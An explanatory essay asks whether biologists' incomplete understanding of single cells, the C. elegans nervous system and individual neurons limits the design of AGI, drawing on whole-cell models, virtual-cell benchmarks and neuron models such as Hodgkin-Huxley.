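# Does ignorance of cells and nervous systems limit the design of artificial general intelligence?

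## The argument and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do the full range of cognitive work that people can do. A common argument that nobody will build AGI soon is based on gaps in biology. Biologists cannot yet predict everything that a single living cell does, or fully explain the behaviour of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with only 302 neurons, the cells that carry signals in a nervous system. According to this argument, if scientists cannot fully explain the worm's behaviour, a machine with human intelligence must be a very long way off.

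Koch and Tononi (2008), two neuroscientists who study consciousness, made an early and influential form of the comparison in *Can Machines Be Conscious?* They pointed out that researchers had mapped the worm's roughly 6,000 chemical synapses (junctions where one neuron passes a chemical signal to another) in 1986, but that more than two decades later there was "still no working model of how this minimal nervous system functions".

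Koch and Tononi were writing about how to build a conscious machine, not about AGI. They used the worm to explain why they did not expect copying the brain to produce one within a few decades. They thought it more plausible to start from an abstracted, mammal-like design and evolve it. They also argued that a being can be conscious without memory or language, but it is hard to see how a machine could do the full range of human cognitive work without either.

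Later writers drew different conclusions from the worm. Big Think's *Attention Ray Kurzweil* used it to argue against mind uploading, the idea of copying a person's mind into a computer. If nobody can simulate 302 neurons, it argued, there is little hope of simulating 100 billion. In 2025 the journalist Claire Evans, who had reported on a long-running project to simulate the worm, applied the argument to AGI. In *Enter the meadow*, she found "no need to stress" about AGI while "Artificial Worm Intelligence remains such a distant impossibility".

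Written out, the argument runs like this:

1. Biologists do not understand a single cell, or the worm's 302 neurons.
2. The human brain is far more complex than either.
3. Designing AGI requires understanding a brain or copying one.
4. So AGI is far off.

Premises 1 and 2 are about biology and are hard to dispute. In Asterisk's *We can, must, and will simulate nematode brains*, a researcher working on such a simulation still described the problem as open in 2025. Premise 3 is about engineering, so no experiment on worms can establish it, and without it the biology has no obvious bearing on AGI.

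The argument also needs a reason to think that understanding the brain will take a long time. Without one, AGI might not be far off even if it has to wait for that understanding. Big Think's reason was the number of neurons, which increases by a factor of about 300 million from a worm's 302 to a human's 100 billion. But the effort need not grow in proportion to the count. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) proposed that researchers learn in small animals how a neuron's structure determines what it does, and then apply the same rules to large brains. The effort could also grow faster than the count, because some methods that work on small brains fail on large ones. According to Asterisk, light penetrates only about three quarters of a millimetre into tissue, so the microscopes that can image activity across a worm's whole brain cannot do the same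 for a mammal's.

### Neurons, wiring and chemistry

A neuron receives signals from other cells, combines them as changes in the voltage across its outer membrane, and sends its own signal. At a synapse, it sends this signal by releasing a chemical that the next cell detects. Some cells also connect through gap junctions, which let electric current flow directly between them.

A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and by how many synapses. The first was the 1986 worm map, which John White produced in the biologist Sydney Brenner's research group. *Noam Chomsky on Where Artificial Intelligence Went Wrong* (Katz, 2012) reports that Brenner called extending the approach to larger brains a "form of insanity". A connectome does not show how strongly each connection acts, or how much input a neuron needs before it responds.

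A wiring diagram also leaves out most of the chemistry. Neuromodulators are signalling chemicals, such as dopamine and the small protein-like molecules called neuropeptides, that change how neurons respond and can act on cells well away from any synapse. The same wiring can therefore behave differently from one moment to the next. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the commonly studied animals have hundreds of neuromodulatory signals, and researchers have sensors for only a small fraction of them. This makes it less surprising that a complete wiring diagram did not produce a working model.

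### What counts as AGI, and when

A timeline is a forecast of when AGI will exist, usually a date or a set of probabilities over dates. Even "far off" is a vague timeline. Any timeline depends on what its author means by AGI, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes much of the apparent disagreement about dates to different definitions. Expert surveys have often asked about machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires AGI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores AI systems on ten cognitive domains using tests adapted from human psychology. GPT-4 scored 27%, and GPT-5, its 2025 successor, scored 57%.

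Some people think AGI already exists. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought "we're there", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test, and Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports objections from Australian specialists. If Brockman and Huang are right, the conclusion of the worm argument is already false, and so is premise 3, because OpenAI did not first work out how the brain functions. Whether the conclusion and premise 3 are false remains an open question under a stricter definition of AGI.

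The survey definition and the one based on a well-educated adult both concern what a system can do, and neither requires the system to work like a brain inside. Premise 3 is therefore not true by definition and needs a separate argument.

### Three senses of "understand"

The word "understand" appears in premises 1 and 3, and it can mean at least three things: the ability to predict something, to explain it, or to build something that does the same job.

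A groom who has looked after a horse for years can predict that it will shy at a flapping sheet, but may not know what goes on in its nerves. A physiologist can explain how the horse's muscles turn feed into pulling power, but may be unable to predict whether it will shy. An engineer can build a car that does the horse's job on the road, possibly without either kind of knowledge. *The Promise of AGI and Neuroscience*, an essay from the software research company Galois, also compares cars with horses, and says early carmakers were unlikely to have been obsessing over horse physiology. A car can do the horse's job on the road without doing everything a horse does, such as grazing or having foals.

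When people say that biologists do not understand the worm, they mean that biologists cannot predict its behaviour or fully explain it. Premise 3 is obviously true only if "understand" means knowing how to build something, and then it means little more than that engineers cannot build AGI until they know how to build it. The argument from the worm to AGI needs premise 3 to be true when "understand" means predict or explain, and that is much less obvious. *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* is about as pessimistic about the worm as anyone, and doubts that scientists will fully explain even the simplest worm nervous system in the foreseeable future. It still holds that this does not make brain-inspired AGI hard, because an engineer could copy the brain's high-level algorithms and ignore how neurons carry them out. This is an undemonstrated opinion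 about engineering, but it is consistent with the paper's doubts about the worm.

The linguist Noam Chomsky has defended the link between explaining intelligence and building it. In *Noam Chomsky on AI*, an interview with Danaylov (2013), he said that "a program is a theory" written for a machine to execute, and that people are "eons away" from designing a theory of being smart. Calling a program a theory is fair when someone writes it line by line, since each line expresses something the programmer has worked out. The description fits a modern neural network less well, because its programmers write a training procedure that sets billions of numbers nobody chose and nobody can fully interpret.

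Chomsky separates predicting from explaining. He told Katz that statistics on past weather could give a pretty good approximation of tomorrow's weather, but that meteorologists want to know how weather works. He clearly values the explanation more. But under the usual definition of AGI, a system only has to perform well.

People sometimes cite the physicist Richard Feynman's remark "What I cannot create, I do not understand" in this debate. Evans quoted it in a magazine feature about the worm, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted. The remark implies that anyone who understands something can create it. The worm argument depends on the converse, that nobody can create what nobody understands, which does not follow. For example, horse breeders produced faster horses for centuries before anyone knew what a gene was.

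### Simulation and emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues, following a 2008 report by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, call a model a simulation if it matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, whether or not it works the same way inside. An emulation matches the outputs by reproducing their internal causes at a stated level of detail. Researchers choose that level, which might be neurons and synapses or individual molecules. Nobody yet knows which details a faithful copy of a brain would need.

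Their example is a language model (a program that learns to produce text) trained on one person's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns in the diary and can imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. If someone asks about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely make up something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would contain the memory, if there was one, and could retrieve it or report that it was missing. The model cannot do this because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

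Lifelike behaviour is thus poor evidence of a faithful copy. Tuthill and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, showed this by connecting the worm's connectome to a computer model of a fruit fly's body. They fed the connectome sensory information from the fly's body and trained an artificial neural network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The virtual fly walked very realistically. Worms have no legs, and the team called its creation "biologically meaningless". A few weeks later, videos of a fly connectome supposedly playing video games spread online, and Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explained that nobody had uploaded a fly. The maker of the Beat Saber demonstration had said that it was overtrained on a single music track and did not work on others.

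Critics who cite the worm are mostly objecting to the lack of an emulation, but AGI does not have to emulate anything. It need not even be a simulation in the strict sense, since it does not have to match the outputs of any particular person. The diary example suggests a better objection, which is that systems trained on human writing might do well on familiar material and fail on anything new. ARC-AGI-3 tests for this directly, using unfamiliar interactive environments in which an AI system gets no instructions and has to infer the goal. According to AGI Society, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software set-up and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between steps. These environments cover only one kind of novelty, but a system that could only echo its training text should not do well in them.

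### Four readings of the argument

People cite the worm to make different arguments, and a fact that refutes one may not affect another.

On the *necessity reading*, AGI cannot be designed until scientists understand the brain. This is the strongest form of premise 3. The Galois essay raises the point about horses but ends up close to this position, calling theories of how circuits of neurons support intelligence "essential" to AGI. Paul Allen and Mark Greaves's "complexity brake" is a related idea. An AGI built without such theories would refute the necessity reading. The reading also becomes less plausible each time engineers produce a broad cognitive ability without knowing how brains do it.

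The *evidence reading* is more modest. It treats the failure to model a worm as a sign that AGI is far off, without making one a condition of the other. How good a sign is it? That depends on whether the failure is more likely in a world where AGI is distant than in a world where it is near:

odds of "near" after the failure = odds of "near" before × P(failure | near) / P(failure | distant)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives near and distant AGI even odds, and thinks the worm would remain unmodelled with probability 0.8 if AGI were near and 0.9 if it were distant. Learning that the worm is still unmodelled lowers their probability of near AGI from 50% to about 47%. If the two probabilities were equal, their estimate would not change. A finding that worm modellers are stuck on something AI engineers do not face would therefore count against this reading. Missing measurements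 are a good candidate for such an obstacle. Asterisk attributes the stalled worm projects largely to a lack of data about how living neurons behave, whereas an AI engineer can read every number in an artificial network.

The *computation reading* is that neurons are so complex that matching a brain would take far more computing power than forecasters assume. Galois cites evidence that a single neuron can solve XOR, a logic problem in which the right answer is "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on. A simple model neuron, which adds up its inputs and compares the total with a threshold, cannot do this. If a real neuron does the work of a small network, estimates that treat it as one simple unit are too low. This reading would be less plausible if neuroscientists showed that a model neuron that takes much less computation to run captures everything that matters for thinking, or if engineers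 matched human cognitive work with less computing power than the brain estimates imply.

Finally, the *impossibility reading* says that software can never reproduce living or cognitive systems. Evans comes near it in writing that the dynamics of living systems "remain impossible to capture and model at scale". A validated emulation of any animal would refute this reading for living systems, and the worm is the obvious candidate. The emulation would have to respond to a poke as a real worm does and keep behaving like one over time. For cognition, a working AGI would be enough, even if we still didn't understand the worm. Koch and Tononi, whose remark started much of this debate, rejected the impossibility reading even for consciousness, because they saw no reason in theory why a machine could not be conscious.

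## How much is understood about a single cell

Whether biologists understand a single cell depends on the cell. A human cell has about 20,000 genes that code for proteins, the molecules that do most of a cell's work. Some bacteria have only about 500 genes. If biologists cannot explain how one of these bacteria works, they have little hope of explaining a neuron, so the simplest bacteria are the best test of premise 1.

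### What a circuit diagram has that a biologist's diagram lacks

*Can a biologist fix a radio?* (Lazebnik, 2002) asks how biologists would repair a broken transistor radio. Lazebnik studied apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves. Researchers in his field were publishing about 10,000 papers a year but remained almost as confused as before. The radio had about a hundred components, roughly as many as a fairly complex signalling pathway in a cell. Lazebnik suggested that biologists would get money to buy many working radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time to see which removals stopped the music. Eventually they would have a catalogue of the parts, a list of the connections, and a record of what happens when each part is missing.

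The catalogue would be enough to fix a radio with a burnt-out part, because the part would look different. It would not help much if several components were out of tune, because tuning does not change how a part looks or what it connects to. Lazebnik wrote that all living cells have tunable components.

Lazebnik attributed an engineer's ability to fix the radio to the language engineers use. A circuit diagram gives each component's key values in a notation that every engineer reads the same way, so they can calculate what the circuit will do. A typical biologist's diagram has the protein that most interests the biologist in the middle and arrows to everything else, and nobody can calculate much from it.

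One objection is that biologists know too little to describe cells like this. Lazebnik replied that they might not find out what they need to measure until they try. If a calculated value disagrees with a measured one, something is missing from the description, and biochemists had discovered new enzymes that way. (His own radio stayed broken, partly because he had lost its circuit diagram.)

### How to model a whole cell

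A whole-cell model is a computer model meant to include every known gene and process of one cell. It is the nearest thing biology has to Lazebnik's circuit diagram. The first software for simulating cells was E-CELL, according to *On an algorithmic definition for the components of the minimal cell*. But the first model that arguably covered nearly all of a cell's molecules came from Karr, Sanghvi and colleagues (2012), in *A Whole-Cell Computational Model Predicts Phenotype from Genotype*. They modelled *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with 525 genes that infects the human urogenital tract.

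They first used more than 900 publications and databases to work out what each gene's product does, often by finding a similar gene in a better-studied organism. They also listed the cell's chemical reactions and collected more than 1,900 measured quantities, such as reaction rates. Then they sorted the genes into 28 processes and wrote a sub-model for each, using whatever mathematics suited it. For metabolism, they used a method that looks for reaction rates at which the cell makes each substance as fast as it uses it. They treated protein breakdown as a series of random events with a known average rate.

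The sub-models share 16 variables that describe the state of the cell, including the number of copies of each molecule. For each simulated second, the program divides the available molecules among the sub-models, runs each sub-model separately, and updates the shared variables with the results. It repeats this thousands of times until the cell divides. The processes in a real cell constantly affect one another, but Karr and colleagues assumed that ignoring this for one second at a time would make little difference. Simulating one cell's life takes about a day on a single processor core, according to *Summary of the DREAM8 Parameter Estimation Challenge*.

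The model matched the bacterium's doubling time and chemical composition, but this is only mildly impressive because the team had used those data to build it. They also checked it against data they had held back. For example, 70% of the concentrations it predicted for small molecules were within a factor of ten of one set of measurements from another bacterium, *Escherichia coli*. They then deleted each gene in turn from the simulated cell. For 79% of the genes, the simulation matched laboratory results on whether the bacterium could live without the gene.

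The simulated cells varied a lot in how long they took to start copying their DNA, but much less in the length of their whole cell cycle. Cells that started late had built up a larger stock of DNA's building blocks, so they copied faster and caught up. Nobody had programmed in this explanation, and it would have been hard to get the idea from a diagram of arrows. Whether real cells do the same is a separate question.

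One of the model's apparent errors was useful in just the way Lazebnik had hoped a quantitative description would be. The model predicted that cells without a gene called *lpdA* would die, although an earlier experiment had classed the gene as non-essential. When the team grew the mutant, it survived but grew poorly. They searched the genome for another enzyme that might be doing the missing enzyme's job, and found a good candidate that would need to work at only about 5% of its maximum rate.

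The model falls well short of a circuit diagram in other ways. Its processes account for only about half of the energy that the cell produces. Much of the data came from other species because *M. genitalium* is hard to study in the laboratory. Karr and colleagues called their work a "first draft". The model also isn't written in a language that any trained biologist can read at a glance. *Multi-scale models of whole cells* puts its length at nearly 3,000 pages of code.

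### A cell with as few genes as possible

Another approach is to simplify the cell. Strychalski, Hutchinson and colleagues (2016), in *Design and synthesis of a minimal bacterial genome*, announced JCVI-syn3.0, a bacterium named after the J. Craig Venter Institute (JCVI). The team started from a relative of *M. genitalium* and kept only the genes whose loss stopped growth or severely slowed it. According to JCVI's *First Minimal Synthetic Bacterial Cell*, 473 genes remained, and 149 of them had no known function.

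So the team had made a living thing without knowing what nearly a third of its genes were for. They made only its genome, which they put into an existing bacterium, and they found out which genes to include largely by trial and error. Elizabeth Strychalski, quoted by JCVI, later said that biologists' capacity to write genomes "has rapidly outpaced our ability to predict phenotype from genotype", that is, to predict an organism's traits from its genes.

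JCVI-syn3A is a sturdier version with 493 genes. Seven of the genes that researchers put back let it divide and look like an ordinary bacterium, and the roles of five of those seven had been unknown.

The number of unexplained genes has fallen since 2016. *Fundamental behaviors emerge from simulations of a living minimal cell* (Thornburg, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) counted 87 among syn3A's 452 protein-coding genes, or about a fifth. In 2026, *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides* put the share for syn3.0 at about 15% of 438 proteins, or about 65, and used computational methods to predict what roughly a quarter of those do. The counts cover two slightly different organisms and may not use the same rules, so they do not give an exact rate of progress. *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* identified 30 genes of unclear function that syn3A cannot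 live without.

### Simulating the minimal cell

The 2022 model of syn3A came in two versions. One treated the cell's chemicals as evenly mixed and simulated a whole cell cycle. Of 207 simulated cells, 174 completed the cycle, and the rest ran out of a molecule they needed to take in sugar. The cells that completed it doubled their surface area in 97 minutes on average, while the measured doubling time was 105 minutes. The other version placed molecules in three-dimensional space, which took so much computing that the team simulated only eight cells, for 20 minutes of cell time each. Those 20 minutes took 8 to 10 hours to simulate on a graphics processor (GPU).

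At least one of the model's results was clearly wrong. In growing cultures, Thornburg and colleagues found more than three copies of the place where DNA copying starts for every copy of the place where it ends, which means that cells often begin a second round of copying before finishing the first. The model's rules did not allow this, so its ratio could not go above two. The team also had to tune the model in the way Lazebnik described. They raised the number of copies of one sugar-processing enzyme from a measured 227 to 775, based on its concentration in *E. coli*, so that the reaction rates would make sense.

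In March 2026, the same group published a model that follows the cell in three dimensions through its entire cycle, including division. *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D* (Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model reproduces the ratio the earlier model missed, the number of ribosomes (the machines that build proteins) and how long the cell's RNA messages last. The average doubling time was within about two minutes of the real cell's. According to QCB (2026), the Illinois research centre behind the work, simulating 50 cells took 15,000 GPU-hours, with each cell taking four to six days on two GPUs.

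Some of the agreement comes from fitting rather than prediction, because the researchers used new imaging and DNA sequencing data to refine the model as well as to test it. ScienceBlog's *Scientists Simulate an Entire Living Cell Growing and Dividing in 4D* also describes several shortcuts. The model leaves out clusters of ribosomes translating the same messenger RNA, so it makes slightly too little of some large proteins. It has no working mechanism for the ring that pinches the cell in two. It also uses an artificial force to push the two copies of the chromosome apart, because nobody is sure how the real cell does it. *Chromosome segregation in a minimal bacterial cell driven by SMC protein complexes* reports progress on that question, but how much each possible mechanism contributes in bacteria is still unsettled.

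The unexplained genes cause a more serious problem. Deleting any of the 30 essential genes of unclear function kills a living cell, but has little effect in a model where the gene's protein has no function. A model can therefore predict the timing of the cell cycle to within two minutes and still be wrong about whether the cell will live.

### Why human cells are much harder

Nobody has built a comparable model of a human cell. Computing power is one reason, though perhaps not the main one. A human cell 15 micrometres across has about 50,000 times the volume of syn3A and takes about a day to divide. If the computing time for the 2026 model grew only in proportion to the cell's volume and the length of its cycle, simulating one human cell cycle would take about 200 million GPU-hours. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs could do that in about three months, if programmers could divide the work among that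 many GPUs. This estimate is very rough and probably too low, since a human cell also has a nucleus and other internal compartments that syn3A lacks, and a model of a neuron would also have to include electrical signalling.

Even with such a cluster, biologists would not know what to put into the model. They do not have this information even for *E. coli*, probably the best-studied bacterium. *The microbial unknome, a repertoire for microbial chatting?* estimates that about 1,600 *E. coli* genes, or 34%, lack experimental evidence of what they do. The share of unknown genes is smaller in fission yeast, a single-celled fungus that, like human cells, has a nucleus. *PomBase in 2026* lists 616 of the yeast's 5,058 protein-coding genes as having an unknown role. But that database counts a gene as known once someone has linked it to a broad biological process, whereas a modeller needs to know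 which reactions the protein takes part in and how fast they go.

### Virtual cells trained on data

A different kind of model can be built without knowing all this or writing down any reactions. *AblateCell* (2026) describes virtual cell models as learning to use a cell's molecular state before a perturbation to predict its state afterwards. The perturbation might be a drug or the switching off of a gene. Much of the training data comes from experiments that switch off different genes in a large pool of cells, often human ones, and then measure the activity of thousands of genes in each cell.

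Researchers test how well these models predict data held back from training, either for some perturbations or for entire cell types. The results so far are fairly disappointing. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) notes that simple baselines often match the models. One such baseline, described in *PerturbDiff* (2026), averages the observed cells that received the same perturbation and predicts that average for every cell. *PerturbDiff* introduces a more elaborate model with errors equal to or lower than those of strong competitors, but a simple linear model remained competitive on some measures of error.

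Choosing a fair score is also difficult. Suppose an experiment measures 10,000 genes, and switching off one of them noticeably changes 100 others. A model that always predicts "no change" will be about right for 99% of the genes but won't show what the perturbation did. *AI Scientists for Building Virtual-Cell Models* (2025) therefore also computes scores on only the genes that changed. Another problem is that cells respond to many different perturbations in partly the same way, so a model can score well by learning the shared response without learning anything about the particular gene.

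*VCBench* (2026) tested nine models and found that they generalised only to a limited extent to perturbations missing from their training data. In tests that switched off several genes at once, all nine did better when more of those genes had appeared in training. The Virtual Cell Challenge, an open competition, is harder because contestants must predict responses in cell lines for which they have seen no perturbed cells. They can't copy the answer from a similar line, because the test lines resemble the nearest public line less than the main training lines resemble one another.

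Even a virtual cell with better scores would not explain why a cell behaves as it does. *PertReason* (2026) argues that researchers should judge these models partly on whether they can give a biologically plausible mechanism for each prediction. With a whole-cell model, by contrast, researchers can trace each prediction back through the reactions that produced it, but they first have to find out what those reactions are.

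### Which cells biologists can predict, explain or build

Biologists can predict a good deal about how the minimal cell normally grows, but less about what happens when they delete one of its genes. They can explain most of what its genes do, but not how it separates its chromosomes or why it needs some of its proteins. In 2016, they could already build its genome and get it to work in an existing bacterium, though they understood the cell considerably less well than they do now.

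Whole-cell models of *E. coli* exist, but the gaps are larger, and about a third of its genes lack experimental evidence of function. Biologists can explain many individual processes in a human cell in detail, but they cannot predict the cell's overall behaviour from its parts, and models trained on data cannot yet do so either. Nobody can build a human cell from scratch. Premise 1 is therefore true of human cells in all three senses of "understand". It is only partly true of the simplest bacteria, because biologists have made more progress in building them than in explaining them.

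## What a single neuron computes

Biologists cannot yet explain every gene in the simplest bacteria, so a complete account of a neuron is a long way off, but an engineer may not need one. A neuron affects the rest of the brain mainly through the signals it sends, so it might be enough to describe how it turns incoming signals into outgoing ones and ignore the chemistry that keeps it alive. Neuroscientists have written descriptions of this kind that range from a single equation to several thousand.

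A typical neuron in the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, receives signals at thousands of synapses. Most of these are on its dendrites, thin branches that carry the effect of each signal towards the cell body. If the voltage there rises high enough, the neuron fires a spike, a voltage pulse that lasts about a millisecond and travels along an output fibre to other neurons.

### The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron

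The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron is a simple model that adds up its inputs, slowly loses charge, and fires at a threshold. Neuromatch, which teaches computational neuroscience online, writes it like this:

τ dV/dt = −(V − E) + I/g

V is the voltage across the cell's membrane and E is its resting value. I is the incoming current, g is how easily charge leaks out through the membrane, and τ is a time constant that sets how slowly the voltage changes. The first term on the right pulls the voltage back to rest, and the second pushes it away. When V reaches the threshold, the model neuron fires and V drops back to a low value.

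Suppose that τ is 20 milliseconds, each incoming signal raises the voltage by 5 millivolts (mV), and the threshold is 20 mV above rest. Four signals arriving together raise the voltage by 20 mV, and the neuron fires. If they arrive 10 milliseconds apart, the voltage falls to about 61% of its height above rest before each new signal, because e^(−10/20) ≈ 0.61. The peaks are then 5, 8, 9.9 and 11 mV above rest, and the neuron does not fire. Even if signals kept arriving at that spacing forever, the voltage would never rise more than 13 mV above rest.

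The units in an artificial neural network are simpler still. Each one multiplies its inputs x₁, x₂ and so on by weights, adds the results, and applies a function f:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The constant b shifts the total up or down. According to *Deep learning for computational biology*, the most popular choice of f turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training adjusts the weights and constants. The formula has no term for leakage or time.

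Even so, a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron is roughly an artificial unit with a short memory. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) trained a network with a single hidden unit to predict the spikes of a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 synapses from the last 80 milliseconds of its input. The network predicted the spikes almost perfectly, and its hidden unit had learned positive weights for inputs that raise the voltage, negative weights for inputs that lower it, and smaller weights for older inputs.

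### The Hodgkin-Huxley equations

In the integrate-and-fire model, firing at a threshold is a rule that the modeller adds. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley explained in 1952 where spikes come from, using measurements on the giant nerve fibre of a squid. Their model describes charged atoms (ions) flowing through channels, which are protein pores in the membrane:

C dV/dt = I − g_K n⁴(V − E_K) − g_Na m³h(V − E_Na) − g_L(V − E_L)

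C is the membrane's capacitance, or how much charge it takes to change the voltage by a given amount, and I is again the incoming current. The three terms after it are the currents carried by potassium, sodium, and a general leak. Each g is a conductance, or how easily the ions would flow if all the channels of that type were open. Each E is the voltage at which the flow would stop. The *1-page summary of the HH model* lists typical E values of −77 mV for potassium and +60 mV for sodium, so open potassium channels pull the voltage down towards −77 mV and open sodium channels push it up towards +60 mV.

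The variables n, m and h lie between 0 and 1 and give the chance that a gate in a channel is open. A potassium channel has four n gates, and ions pass only if all four are open, which is why n appears to the fourth power. If n doubles from 0.4 to 0.8, the share of open channels rises sixteenfold, from 2.6% to 41%. A sodium channel has three m gates and one h gate. Each variable has its own equation, and the one for n is:

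dn/dt = (n∞(V) − n) / τₙ(V)

Here n∞(V) is the value n would settle at if the voltage stayed at V, and τₙ(V) sets how long that takes. The equations for m and h have the same form.

Together, the four equations produce a spike. Incoming current raises the voltage, and the m gates open quickly. Sodium flows in, which raises the voltage further and opens more m gates. Then the slower h gates close, the n gates open, and potassium flows out until the voltage has fallen again.

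*Beyond LIF Neurons on Neuromorphic Hardware* describes Eugene Izhikevich's comparison of 11 spiking neuron models. Only the Hodgkin-Huxley model both could reproduce every firing pattern on his list and had terms that correspond to something physical in the cell, but it needs more computation than simpler models.

### What the equations leave out

The original Hodgkin-Huxley parameters cover only one type of sodium channel and one type of potassium channel, as the textbook *Neuronal Dynamics* points out. Real neurons have many more types, some of which let in calcium or respond to conditions inside the cell.

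Both models also treat the neuron as a single point with one voltage, but in a real neuron the voltage differs from branch to branch. Many dendrites are also active, meaning they have their own voltage-sensitive channels and can produce local spikes that may never reach the cell body. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model human neuron could produce about 25 separate local spikes at once without firing, compared with 14 in a rat neuron.

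Both sets of equations use constant conductances, so they leave out plasticity, the lasting change in synapses and channels that underlies learning. Artificial networks have a counterpart in training, although engineers usually stop adjusting the weights before people use the network.

Finally, the equations omit most signalling inside the cell. Some receptors set off chains of chemical reactions that alter channels or switch genes on. *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2026) points out that synapses vary widely in their proteins, and that two synapses can look alike under a microscope but behave differently. It proposes training a program to predict a synapse's behaviour from detailed images of its molecules. This would require images and electrical measurements of the same tissue, which nobody has yet collected.

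Modellers can add a lot of this to the Hodgkin-Huxley equations. They usually divide the neuron into hundreds of compartments, each with its own voltage and channels, and solve the equations for all of them together.

### XOR in a human dendrite

XOR, the problem of detecting when exactly one of two inputs is on, shows what active dendrites can add. A simple unit that fires when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than a threshold θ cannot solve it with any choice of weights. When both inputs are off, the total is zero and the unit must stay silent, so θ cannot be negative. Either input alone must make the unit fire, so w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than θ. But then w₁ + w₂ is also greater than θ, so the unit wrongly fires when both inputs are on.

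In *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*, Gidon, Zolnik and colleagues (2020) recorded from the cell body and a dendrite of the same neuron, in pieces of human cortex kept alive outside the body. They discovered a new kind of spike, carried by calcium, in the dendrite. A normal spike is about the same size however strong the stimulus, but these spikes were largest when the stimulus was just strong enough to trigger them, and they shrank as it got stronger.

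The team then built a computer model of the neuron with this property. The model dendrite responded to either of two inputs alone but hardly at all to both together, which is XOR. The team observed the calcium spikes in living tissue, but the XOR result comes from the model. According to Shapira and colleagues, the cell body in the same model fired when either input or both were on, so the neuron's final output was not XOR.

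Li, Sun and Zang (2026), in *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*, got an XOR-like output from the cell body in models of three human neurons. Either of two groups of synapses, active alone, made the cell fire. When both groups were active, they held the dendrite at such a high voltage that it could not produce separate spikes, and this block spread to the cell body. When the synapses were active at random, independent times, the pattern appeared in at least 18 of 20 runs of every condition they repeated. It failed completely when all the synapses in a group were active at the same instant. Nobody has checked whether living neurons respond like this to natural input.

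It is also unclear how special human neurons are. Matthew Larkum, a senior member of the 2020 team, said almost nothing was known about these dendrites in other species, according to ECN Berlin. This type of activity could be unusually complex in humans or unusually simple in rodents.

The finding does refute the idea that one neuron is equivalent to one simple unit. But XOR is hard only for a *single* unit. If f turns negative totals into zero, two units and a subtraction are enough:

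f(x₁ + x₂) − 2f(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

This gives 0 when both inputs are off, 1 when one is on, and 0 when both are on.

### How large a network it takes to imitate a neuron

XOR is only one function, and Beniaguev, Segev and London wanted to measure everything a neuron does with its inputs. They looked for the smallest artificial network they could train to imitate a neuron.

The researchers used a detailed model of a neuron because nobody can record all of a living neuron's inputs and outputs. They modeled a pyramidal neuron, the main excitatory type in the cortex, from layer 5 of a rat's brain. The model had the neuron's real three-dimensional shape, with 12 ion channels in each dendritic compartment and synapses all over its dendrites. The researchers stimulated these synapses in random patterns. At most, the input was equivalent to 8,000 excitatory synapses each active once a second and 2,000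 inhibitory ones each active four times a second. The model neuron fired about once a second on average.

The artificial network received the recent input to every synapse in steps of one millisecond and predicted the voltage at the cell body and whether the model neuron was firing. During training, an algorithm adjusted the network's weights to reduce the difference between its predictions and the simulation. The researchers then tested the network on simulations they had kept out of training.

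The network that worked was a temporal convolutional network with seven layers of 128 units each. It applies the same weights at every moment and combines longer stretches of time in its later layers. Networks in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer did not work, even when they were deep and wide. The published version of the paper (2021) gives five to eight layers and reports that the temporal convolutional network also did well on inputs very different from its training data. In *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* (Quanta Magazine, 2021), David Beniaguev said he had expected three or four layers to be enough. Most of the successful networks had about 1,000 units.

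Quanta describes the imitation as 99% accurate, but the percentage of correct predictions is a poor measure here because the neuron fired in only about one millisecond out of 1,000. A network that always predicted silence would have been right 99.9% of the time. Beniaguev and colleagues instead tested how well their network distinguished milliseconds with a spike from those without. Given one of each, picked at random, it assigns a higher spike probability to the one with the spike about 99% of the time. The network also accounted for 94.6% of the variation in voltage.

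With the NMDA receptors removed, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units did as well as the seven-layer network had done before. NMDA receptors respond to the chemical that excitatory synapses release, but they let in much more current if the membrane voltage is already high. The effect of one synapse therefore depends on activity at neighbouring synapses, and it lasts for tens of milliseconds. A weighted sum cannot represent this dependence, because each input contributes the same amount regardless of the others. A network with only one hidden unit still failed, so other features of the neuron must contribute some complexity.

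The researchers called their measure an upper bound because a smaller network might imitate the neuron just as well. They tried only two kinds of network, and training does not always find the best weights. Michael London told Quanta that the number of layers is not a direct measure of complexity, and the need for 1,000 units does not make a neuron exactly 1,000 times as complex as one unit. The work also compares one model with another, as the computational neuroscientist Grace Lindsay pointed out, so a living neuron could be more complex than its model in ways that nobody has measured.

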